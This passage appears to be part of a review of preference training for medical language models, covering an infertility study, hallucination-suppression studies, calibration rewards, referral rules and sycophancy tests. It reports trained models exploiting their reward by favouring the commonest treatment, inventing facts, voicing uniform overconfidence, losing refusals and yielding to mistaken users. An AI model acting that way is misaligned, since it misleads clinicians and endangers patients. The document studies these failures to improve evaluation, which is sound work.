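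Even with perfect scoring, the average score can hide a decline on high-risk cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) used simulated patients, for whom the value of every decision is known exactly. In one task, a 4-billion-parameter model decides whether to renew a prescription and can first ask about matters such as kidney function. Its score is the value of the decision minus 0.03 for each question. GRPO raised the average score on new cases from 0.318 after SFT to 0.431, but the score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per case instead of 2.8, which slightly reduces the penalty for every patient but can lead to much worse decisions for a few. There were only seven high-risk cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

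### Four methods on one hospital's records

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, compared automatic scores with specialists' opinions of the same models. They used 8,201 patient records from 2020 to 2022 from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The model had to explain its reasoning and make five decisions from details such as age, hormone levels and medical history: the type of infertility, the initial diagnosis, the treatment (11 options), the regimen for stimulating the ovaries (12 options) and the starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone used for stimulation.

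The researchers used 6,559 records for SFT, 821 for validation and 821 for the final test. The correct decisions came from the patients' charts, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, following examples physicians had prepared. The starting model was OpenBioLLM-8B, which *Clinical Validation of Medical-based Large Language Model Chatbots on Ophthalmic Patient Queries* (2026) lists as already trained with DPO on general medical data. Because the SFT model already includes this preference training, the study measures what further preference training adds.

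For DPO and GRPO, Liu and colleagues selected 1,678 samples from the records outside the test set. Fifty covered two rare or difficult treatments, 628 came from categories the SFT model often got wrong, and 1,000 were a general mixture. For the fourth method, prompting, they gave the SFT model two treatment guidelines and instructed it to use them only when unsure.

In an earlier version of the study, posted under the same title, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) describe running the SFT model on both the training and test sets while building these samples. In the journal version, they explain that they used the test outputs only to evaluate the SFT model, and that they checked for overlap and found none.

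The GRPO reward compared four of the five decisions with the chart:

$$r = 0.3\,T + 0.3\,S + 0.2\,I + 0.2\,D$$

$T$, $S$ and $I$ are 1 if the treatment, stimulation regimen and infertility type match the chart, and 0 otherwise. $D$ is 1 if the dose is within 25 international units (IU) of the charted one, 0.5 if it is within 50, and 0 beyond that. Doctors usually adjust this dose in steps of 25 IU, so the researchers treated a difference of one step as acceptable. If the model gets the infertility type and treatment right but chooses a different regimen and misses the dose by 50 IU, it scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The initial diagnosis and the reasoning don't count toward the score.

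### Results by field

| Field | SFT | Prompting | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type (accuracy) | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment (accuracy) | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation regimen (accuracy) | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one correct | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
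| Initial diagnosis, all correct | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| Average dose error (IU) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the highest average accuracy, but it led SFT by less than half a point. Of the four decisions in its reward, GRPO did better than SFT on one, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. It got 22 more treatments right out of 821, but 11 fewer regimens. The gain in treatment accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.118). The journal abstract illustrates GRPO's strength partly with its regimen accuracy and dose error, although SFT did better on both.

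Excluding the dose, these changes add about 0.004 to the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.3 × 0.027 − 0.3 × 0.013). GRPO therefore barely raised the reward it was optimizing when tested on new patients. Its clearest gain was in the initial diagnosis, which was not rewarded. GPT-4o judged the initial diagnoses and had also written the reasoning used to train the SFT model, so its judgements may partly reflect familiar phrasing.

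No method produced a model that chose regimens well. Averaged over the 12 regimens, F1 was between 6% and 8%. A model that always named the same regimen and was right 63% of the time would score about 6.5%. The high accuracy seems to come mostly from naming the most common regimen, and the researchers' error analysis shows that the SFT model named it too often.

After DPO, the share of answers with at least one correct initial diagnosis fell by more than half. According to Liu and colleagues' preprint, the preferred answer in each pair was the one from the patient's chart, with reasoning added, and the rejected answer came from the SFT model. In 300 of the samples, the SFT model had already chosen the right treatment and regimen. Many rejected answers probably contained correct diagnoses too, and DPO trains against every part of a rejected answer, including the correct ones.

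The researchers think the useful signal was diluted because the two answers shared so much text. This fits Razin's finding that DPO can lower the probability of both answers when they are similar. The overlap doesn't explain why the diagnosis got worse and the treatment didn't, but the diagnosis is free text, which can go wrong in more ways than a choice from a list.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether DPO had simply had too little training.

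| Field | 1 pass | 2 passes | Up to 10 passes, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.2% | 72.0% | 53.6% |
| Treatment | 75.0% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Stimulation regimen | 60.9% | 38.0% | 18.0% |
| Average dose error (IU) | 45.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 |

One extra training pass, about 190 updates, made the model lose most of its knowledge about treatment. Its final score was 9.4%, about what random guessing among 11 treatments would give, while always answering "standard IVF" would have scored 59%. Early stopping based on validation loss didn't prevent the collapse, which supports Mahadik's warning that this loss is a poor indicator of performance on the real task.

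The researchers describe the collapse as a well-known result of repeated passes over fixed pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the legal model described earlier did best with three passes. The pairs themselves are another plausible cause. The longer runs changed only the number of passes, so they don't show whether an added SFT term or better pairs would have kept the model stable.

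### What two specialists preferred

Two reproductive medicine specialists who co-wrote the study reviewed 100 test cases. They rated the SFT and GRPO answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Criterion | SFT | GRPO | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | 0.07 |
| Feasibility of the treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.06 |

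The preprint reported significant differences in reasoning and feasibility, with adjusted p-values of 0.048 and 0.045. For the journal version, the researchers analyzed the same ratings with a test better suited to five-point scales and a stricter correction. Neither difference remained significant, so the preprint's findings are fragile.

The reviewers also hardly agreed with each other. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.05. Liu and colleagues argue that kappa is uninformative here because almost all the ratings were 3, 4 or 5, and point out that the reviewers were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. But two people scoring at random in the same overall proportions would be within one point 93.4% of the time. They would give identical scores 46% of the time, compared with only 41% for the reviewers.

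The researchers also report two measures that are less sensitive to lopsided ratings, with values of 0.26 and 0.32. The lower value assumes that chance would spread ratings evenly over all five points. If only the three points the reviewers used were counted, it would be about 0.12.

The strongest evidence for SFT comes from a separate question, in which the reviewers chose the best of three answers: SFT's, GRPO's, and the charted plan with reasoning that GPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited. They chose SFT 51.2% of the time, GRPO 26.2% and the charted plan 22.6%. Between the two models alone, they preferred SFT in 66.2% of comparisons, a statistically significant difference.

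One reviewer preferred SFT 77.5% of the time and the other 54%. With 100 cases, a reviewer choosing at random would produce a split at least as uneven as 54 to 46 about half the time. The first reviewer clearly did prefer the SFT answers, but a third specialist might agree with either reviewer.

Experts can agree closely when they compare models. In *Dr. Assistant* (2026), 11 physicians compared the questions that different models would ask a patient. At least two physicians judged each pair, and kappa was 0.955. Their task may have been relatively easy, since the winner is obvious when models differ greatly.

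### Gains and losses by treatment

The 11 treatments fall into three families. In standard IVF, an embryologist mixes eggs and sperm in a dish. In ICSI, the embryologist injects one sperm into each egg, usually because of a problem with the sperm. PGT tests embryos for genetic faults before transfer. The table shows F1 for the larger subgroups and for two small ones.

| Treatment | Test cases | SFT | GRPO |
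|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IVF | 483 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| Standard ICSI | 96 | 60.1 | 54.2 |
| IVF with a short insemination time | 76 | 17.0 | 23.5 |
| PGT for structural rearrangements | 49 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| ICSI with sperm taken from the testicle | 33 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| PGT for single-gene disorders | 16 | 56.0 | 76.9 |
| IVF and ICSI combined | 16 | 6.2 | 0 |

The gain in PGT for single-gene disorders is only three more patients (10 of 16 instead of 7). The published precision and recall show a larger shift towards standard IVF. GRPO correctly identified 25 more standard IVF cases than SFT did, which exceeds its overall net gain of 22 treatments, but 9 fewer standard ICSI cases. It predicted standard IVF 549 times, compared with 523 for SFT and 483 in the charts. Much of GRPO's improvement therefore came from predicting the most common treatment more often. A couple who need ICSI but get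 standard IVF may end up with few or no fertilised eggs.

Liu and colleagues suggest that performance on ICSI suffered because sperm test results appeared only in the free-text history, while most of the structured data described the woman. This may well have made ICSI cases harder, but the SFT model had the same data. Every correct treatment received equal credit, so a small shift towards standard IVF was an easy way to increase the reward.

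### How much of a paradox

Liu and colleagues call their result an alignment paradox, in which training improves measured accuracy while making answers less acceptable to clinicians. They base this on the ratings, the choice of best answer and the decline in ICSI, which they describe as independent findings. However, the ratings and the choice of best answer came from the same reviewers and cases. The decline in ICSI is a difference within the automatic results, so it shows that an average can hide a loss, but not that clinicians disagree with the measurements.

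GRPO has a very small lead in the automatic evaluation, and the reviewers' preference for SFT is uncertain. However, the reviewers found unsupported statements slightly less often in GRPO's answers (15%) than in SFT's (18.5%).

The automatic scores and the reviewers' ratings were almost unrelated, even within one model. SFT's plans averaged 4.23 for feasibility when the dose matched the chart exactly and 4.19 when it didn't, and GRPO's averaged 4.07 and 4.10. Whether the treatment and regimen matched made little difference either. Perhaps the specialists considered several plans acceptable where the chart recorded one. The ratings may also have been too noisy, since scores on which two reviewers barely agree can't correlate strongly with a third measure. Either way, one can't conclude that pursuing accuracy damaged the reasoning.

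If GRPO's reasoning did get worse, the reward could explain why. It didn't score the reasoning, and the KL penalty that should have kept the text close to the SFT model's had a weight of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on this reward, and they didn't try another. Ma and colleagues describe medical rewards that also score an answer's logic and its grounding in evidence.

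Murphy and Saenz show that changing the reward can improve results without changing the algorithm, though the same change may not work for every task. In a simulated emergency task, they compared GRPO on the final outcome alone with GRPO that also gave credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's risk. Over three training runs, the extra credit raised the average score from 0.285 to 0.313. The share of moderate-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts was as good as the ideal policy rose from 38% to 67%. In the prescription task, however, the score on high-risk cases remained almost as low as before, at 0.043.

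Other studies found no conflict between scores and clinicians' judgements. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both accuracy on difficult questions and clinicians' ratings of the reasoning. But the study compared the trained model with the untrained one, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to SFT. Zhou and colleagues' study of colonoscopy reports is a closer comparison, because the physicians' score rose when DPO followed SFT.

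### A protocol for the next study

Several features of the infertility study are worth copying, including its separate test set, hidden model names and direct comparison with the SFT model. Most of the changes below address its weaknesses.

The comparison needs a third model that gets further SFT on the cases used in the preference stage, because any gain could otherwise come from further training on those cases. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) includes this control for a model that reads medical images. GRPO did better than continued SFT when both started from the same checkpoint and used the same prompts.

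Researchers should set the test cases aside before any training, and ideally take some from another hospital. The charts in the infertility study reflect one centre's habits, and a model can score well by learning those habits. Specialists could also list every acceptable regimen for a case before seeing the models' answers, so that a reasonable alternative doesn't count as an error.

The number of cases needed depends on how small a preference the test has to detect. If reviewers truly prefer one model two to one, about 70 cases give an 80% chance of a significant result. A 60 to 40 preference needs about 195 cases, and 55 to 45 needs about 780. These figures assume one verdict per case and no ties. Automatic tests also need many cases to detect small differences. *KlinikeBench* (2026) reports diagnostic accuracy on 50 tasks of 39% after SFT and 42% or 44% after GRPO, depending on the reward,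 and describes the gain as uncertain.

Expert reviews need separate results for each subgroup. The 100 reviewed infertility cases had the same mix of treatments as the test set, so they included only about 12 standard ICSI cases and two of PGT for single-gene disorders. Twelve cases are too few to tell whether the specialists also noticed the decline in ICSI. It would be better to sample at least 50 cases from each subgroup where mistakes are dangerous or training data are scarce, then weight the results to match the clinic's usual patients. The subgroups have to be chosen in advance, because with 11 treatments, one will probably look bad by chance.

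Reviewers should not have written training answers, edited rubrics or helped build the model, since they may recognise and favour what they taught it. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* tests models trained with DPO, using physicians recruited through a Spanish medical college's mailing list of 13,000. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record each physician's specialty or experience. This was reasonable for general patient questions, but an infertility study would need to know which reviewers were specialists.

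Two reviewers are too few, even if they are excellent. If neither model were better and the reviewers judged independently, two would still prefer the same model half the time, while six would all do so only 3% of the time. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, warn that different graders may not reproduce a small panel's findings. In their data, agreement between physicians ranged from 67% to 95% depending on the task. They also trained a language model to imitate a panel's scores from as few as two graded cases per task. Such a model can score many more answers, but it reproduces the panel's leniency and quirks, so it can't replace a second panel.

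To limit the work, each of six reviewers could judge half the cases, with three reviewers per case. The results should show each reviewer's preference separately, because an average can hide differences between them. In the infertility study, the average of 66% did not represent either specialist's preference.

Removing the models' names doesn't blind reviewers if one model writes longer answers or always uses the same headings. Researchers can put both answers in one format, randomise their order and, after the ratings, ask reviewers to guess which model wrote which. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding failed. The effect of knowing the source on ratings is harder to measure. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated answers first knowing the source and later without knowing it, but on different questions, so any change in the ratings could come from the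 questions. Showing the same answers to two groups of reviewers, with the source labelled for only one, would avoid this.

**Criteria.** Reviewers should choose the better answer and also rate each answer's safety, accuracy, reasoning and feasibility separately, because clinicians sometimes prefer an answer they rate as less safe. A five-point scale is of little use if 86% of the ratings are 4 or 5, as they were in the infertility study. More specific questions, such as whether the reviewer would follow the plan unchanged and which step they would correct, would produce more varied responses. Training reviewers also helps. The seven specialists who graded Zhou and colleagues' reports practised with a written scoring guide before scoring independently. If an LLM judge does some of the grading, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking it against physicians on each criterion, because a judge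 can agree with them on some criteria but not others.

Before the review starts, the researchers should also write down what would count against the new model. For infertility, they might reject it if it recognises fewer ICSI cases than the SFT model by more than an agreed margin, regardless of its average score.

### Trials with patients

Expert review measures what clinicians think of an answer, but few studies measure whether patients do better. In a systematic review of ways to adapt language models to clinical decisions, Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) judged 25 of 35 studies to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. A minority of the studies had tested their models on data from elsewhere.

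Two randomised trials show what a test in practice involves. Wu, Qian and colleagues, in *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance*, tested EyeFM, a model trained on eye images and clinical text, at one screening centre in China. They randomly assigned 16 ophthalmologists to work with or without it and enrolled 668 participants. Ophthalmologists with EyeFM correctly diagnosed 92.2% of cases, compared with 75.4% for those without it. Participants in the EyeFM group were also more likely to follow advice on managing their condition (70.1% against 49.1%). Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*, point out that the trial didn't measure whether participants kept their sight. Clinicians' corrections can be used to refine EyeFM, but the trial only compared working with and without the system, so it can't show what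 any one stage of training contributed.

The other trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the medical record system with or without help from a language model. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, and it found no sign of harm.

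No published trial seems to have compared an SFT model with the same model after preference training, and the number of patients needed may be the reason. Based on the Kenyan figures, detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would take almost 11,000 patients per group, and more after allowing for the similar outcomes that patients of the same clinician tend to have. The difference between two versions of a model is likely to be smaller than the difference between having a model and having none.

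A hospital that already uses a model to draft notes or plans could run a more modest trial. It could randomly assign each draft to the SFT version or the preference-trained one, not tell the clinician which version wrote it, and record which drafts needed a correction that affected the patient's care. Such corrections are more common than treatment failures, so a few thousand drafts could reveal a difference. Clinicians miss some errors, especially when busy, so independent specialists would also have to check a random sample of the unchanged drafts.

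## Checking for invented facts, false confidence and lost abilities

Preference training can make a model invent more facts, express too much confidence in its answers, or lose abilities it had before, even if its average accuracy holds or rises. Specialists who review the model's drafts can miss an invented detail that sounds plausible, and reviewing infertility plans won't show them how the model now handles a dangerous request. A developer has to test for each problem separately, using the same questions before and after preference training.

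### Invented facts

A model trained on radiologists' reports learns to write phrases such as "unchanged" and "has worsened", which compare an X-ray with an earlier one, even when it receives only one image. Researchers call such unsupported statements hallucinations.

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to suppress invented comparisons with earlier exams. They had GPT-4 remove all comparisons with earlier exams from 19,806 reports written by radiologists, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". Each edited report was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one. In two other versions of the training, lines that appeared in both reports counted half as much or not at all.

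| Training | Reports citing an earlier scan | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.6% | 64% |
| SFT on the edited reports | 56.0% | 61% |
| DPO | 27.4% | 64% |
| DPO, shared lines at half weight | 20.9% | 85% |
| DPO, shared lines ignored | 25.2% | 70% |

The first column comes from a keyword search of 1,383 reports per model. For the second, a radiologist or radiology resident read 33 reports per model and looked for errors likely to affect the patient's care.

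DPO roughly halved the share of reports with an invented comparison, while SFT on the same edited reports didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss was necessary, but by their own counts GPT-4 missed about 40% of the comparisons when it edited the reports. The edited reports still had an average of 1.17 lines with a comparison, and the SFT model's reports had 1.28. SFT seems to have reproduced what GPT-4 left in, so SFT on cleaner reports might have worked without DPO.

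The half-weight version invented the fewest comparisons but made major errors in 28 of 33 reports, compared with 21 for the original model. The sample is small, but an automatic score for correct findings also fell, from 0.20 to 0.17. A developer who chose a model by its hallucination rate alone would have picked the one with the most major errors.

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B turn hospital notes into discharge instructions. A program flagged medical terms in each draft that the notes did not support, and the model revised the draft. The revision became the preferred answer and the first draft the rejected one. Clinicians who didn't know which model wrote each text then counted hallucinations of every kind.

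| Training | Unsupported conditions, procedures and drugs | Contradictions of the notes | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 8 | 29 |
| SFT on clinicians' instructions | 34 | 7 | 57 |
| DPO | 4 | 8 | 15 |

SFT made the text more fluent but nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. This fits Jeong and colleagues' finding that clinicians' notes often contain information the model doesn't have. DPO halved the original number of hallucinations but didn't change the number of contradictions. When the untrained model revised its drafts with the program's help, only one contradiction remained, so the preferred answers probably did correct the contradictions. DPO may have taught the model to leave out doubtful items, which is easier than checking each statement against the notes.

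The benefit also depends on the starting model. DPO cut the count from 26 to 13 in a smaller Llama model but only from 15 to 13 in Gemma-3-4B, according to a single clinician. GRPO's effect is less clear, though the infertility specialists found slightly fewer unsupported statements after GRPO than after SFT.

Studies of general image models also report large reductions in hallucination. *CHiP* (2025), a variant of DPO, lowered several hallucination measures by 45 to 71% relative to the original models. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), DPO lowered one such measure by 10.8 points, but the model's coverage of what was in the images also fell by 1.7 points, which matters because a model can invent less by describing less.

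A useful test has clinicians mark each statement as supported, unsupported or contradicted, and list the important facts that are missing. The rate should be per 100 statements, so that a shorter answer doesn't look better just for being short. If hallucinations rise after SFT, the developer should first remove from the training texts any information the model couldn't have had, then build preference pairs from the model's remaining errors. Alternatively, the developer can have each draft checked and revised before a clinician reads it, which needs no training. In Seethakantha's study, the best version of this method lowered the count from 29 to 22.

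### Measuring false confidence

Expected calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the groups' sizes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.20 |
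| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. A clinic that accepts every answer given with at least 90% confidence would expect 3 errors among the 60 but get 15.

This number doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore also reports calibration bias, which is accuracy minus average confidence. Here it is 0.69 − 0.81 = −0.12, and a negative value means overconfidence.

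Calibration error can also be low when the confidence is useless. A model that was right 69% of the time and assigned 69% confidence to every answer would have an error of zero, but a clinician couldn't tell which answers to check. A second measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

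### Why guessing pays, and how to change that

If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer. GRPO reinforces a lucky guess most strongly when it is the only correct answer in its group.

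Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = z-(c-z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2]-(1-p)\,c^2 = p^2-(c-p)^2$$

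The last term vanishes when $c=p$, so the model gets the highest reward by stating the true probability. The remaining $p^2$ is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer to make its confidence easier to judge.

| Chance of being right | Reward for right answers only | RLCR, stating 100% | RLCR, stating 70% | RLCR, stating 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
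| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.35 | 0.01 |

A guess labelled as a guess still scores 0.01, slightly more than no answer, so RLCR teaches a model to label its guesses. The clinic then has to decide which guesses to ignore.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a logarithmic rule, with a reward of $\log c$ for a correct answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence. Before rescaling, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. This severity suits medicine, where a confident error can go unchecked. But if the reward also shaped the answers, the model could get the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. The researchers prevent this by fixing the answer first and training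 only the stated confidence.

DPO offers no equivalent incentive. *SAVOR* (2026) notes that DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another, but doesn't train it to make its own estimate numerically correct. Preference pairs could include stated confidences, but they would still record only which answer was preferred.

### What happened on medical questions

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions and then tested it on MedQA. Calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. It is encouraging that training on trivia made the model much less overconfident on medical questions, but AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.66, so its confidence was still a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

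The original tests of RLCR used general questions and mathematics. On questions like those in training, calibration error was 0.37 with a reward for right answers alone and 0.03 with RLCR, at nearly the same accuracy. On six other tests, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with a reward for right answers alone, and 0.21 after training with RLCR.

In *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), Xie, Hao and colleagues then tried both rewards on medical images. They trained MedGemma 1.5-4B on questions from SLAKE and tested it on new SLAKE questions and six other medical datasets. They also developed DualRead, small classifiers that use the model's internal state just before and after it answers to estimate whether the answer is right. The classifiers are separate from the model, so they don't change its answers.

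| Source of confidence | Accuracy on SLAKE | Calibration error on SLAKE | AUROC on SLAKE | AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8% | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 67.7% | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 65.7% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| The same GRPO model, read by DualRead | 67.7% | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Training with GRPO raised accuracy by 20 points and lowered calibration error, but the model's stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In one run, the model stated 100% confidence in all 1,061 answers. Calibration error fell because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, which was always high, so a developer who checked only calibration error would have seen an improvement.

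RLCR did better on SLAKE, but in the run that Xie and colleagues examined closely, its confidence was always 0 or 100%. The formula favours intermediate values for uncertain answers, but GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about confidence rewards in general. If a model almost never states 70%, training has few examples of 70% to reward.

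DualRead's near-perfect result on SLAKE shows that the trained model still contained information about its own errors. SAPLMA, an older and simpler classifier, did almost as well on SLAKE (0.94) and better on the six other datasets (0.69), so the benefit comes mostly from using a separate reader. No reader worked well on every dataset. On 1,000 chest X-ray questions, DualRead's AUROC was 0.55, while showing the model its answer and asking whether it was correct gave 0.78.

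Xie and colleagues also checked whether confidence depends on the image. They replaced each image with another patient's and looked at the cases where this turned a correct answer into a wrong one. DualRead's confidence fell in about 82% of these cases, while the GRPO model's stated confidence hardly changed.

### When to refer a question to a clinician

A hospital can accept a model's answers above some level of confidence and send the rest to a clinician. To judge this rule, the hospital needs both the error rate among accepted answers and the share of answers sent to clinicians, because a model could avoid all errors by sending every answer to a clinician, which would save no work.

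Xie and colleagues averaged the error rate among accepted answers over every possible cut-off. With DualRead, it was 7.9% on SLAKE, compared with 32.3% if clinicians accepted every answer. On VQA-RAD, a dataset DualRead hadn't been trained on, it was 33.1%, compared with 50.2%. Referral therefore helps less when questions are unfamiliar, which is when a hospital needs it most. Hospitals should set the cut-off using their own cases and check it again when the patients, scanners or model change.

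A reward can also teach the model to abstain. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$, answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k=4$, the model should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The right penalty differs between tasks, since a wrong chemotherapy dose does far more harm than a wrong name for a rash. Training the model to state calibrated confidence is more flexible, because the hospital can then set a different cut-off for each task without retraining. *SAVOR* combines rewards for accuracy, calibration and abstention.

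A model can abstain too often or too rarely, so the test set should include both ordinary questions that it ought to answer and questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as what dose to give a child of unknown weight. In an emergency, "ask a clinician" is useful only if the answer also tells the patient how urgently to do so.

### Lost abilities

Training on medical answers changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. The KL penalty limits changes in the model's answers only on the questions in the training data, so it does little to preserve other behaviour, such as how the model handles a request for a poison.

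Even a short training stage can weaken a model's other abilities. Damani and colleagues used SFT on 500 examples to teach a model to discuss its uncertainty before training it with RLCR on mathematics. Its accuracy on five unrelated tests fell from 47.8% to 43.8%. RLCR without the SFT stage raised accuracy to 50.9%, so SFT was the likely cause. A developer who compared only the original and finished models would have seen the drop but not known which stage to change.

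There is less evidence from specialist preference training. Savage's study and the infertility study report results only for the tasks the models were trained on, so they can't show whether the models kept their general knowledge, followed unrelated instructions or still refused harmful requests. The closest evidence that preference training can weaken refusals comes from Razin's experiment with a general model, where DPO on pairs of similar refusals cut the refusal rate by more than half. Lyu's rubric training raised a medical safety and ethics score, but that score doesn't measure refusals.

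A developer can fill much of this gap with existing tests. These should include a general knowledge exam, instructions that a program can check ("answer in three sentences"), and harmful requests. They should also include harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones, because a poison specialist has to be able to ask about lethal doses. If scores fall, the developer can strengthen the KL penalty, try merging the trained model with the original, or mix general examples into the training data, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Each of these changes can also undo some of the specialist gain, so the developer needs to repeat both sets of tests.

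### Agreement with mistaken users

A model can also become more likely to drop a correct answer when the user objects, a form of sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured this in OLMo-3-7B, a general-purpose model. They took 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly and objected to each answer with messages of varying force. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

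Only 11 of about 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded giving in to a mistake. The policy learned to give in because of a difference between the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the policy picked up this tendency along with the better quality. Training on these pairs alone made the policy give in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

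Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect on the rise in sycophancy, and IPO, ORPO and SimPO did not prevent it either. Sycophancy rose less than half as much with pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models. In Tülu 3, another general model whose pairs came from many models, the official DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy. The rise is therefore avoidable, and taking the preferred answers from several sources is a sensible precaution. Medical developers often use a single source instead. In Savage's summarisation data, GPT-4 wrote every preferred answer and Llama2 wrote every rejected one.

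Human raters can introduce the same fault. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people reward answers that match the user's view, a reward model can learn to favour agreement itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, stresses that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the bias in the comparisons. Physicians who favour answers that correct a patient's mistake might reduce it, while lay raters, who often overlook an answer's endorsement of the mistake, might increase it. This remains a guess, because no one seems to have measured sycophancy in medical models before and after preference training.

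Sycophancy can appear before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models with no post-training already leaned towards an answer when the question included a claim such as "a professor said the answer is B". They largely kept their answers when a user simply objected afterwards, but every post-trained model changed its answer more often than the model it came from. Changing the preference data may therefore do little to reduce the influence of claims included in the question.

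A medical test should check whether a model gives in to a wrong suggestion in the question and to an unsupported objection after a correct answer. The tester can ask what a patient on warfarin should take for a sore knee, once plainly and once with "my doctor said ibuprofen is fine". After a correct answer to the plain question, the tester objects without giving a reason. Some objections should be valid, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. For example, the patient might now mention a liver disease that makes the suggested dose of paracetamol unsafe.
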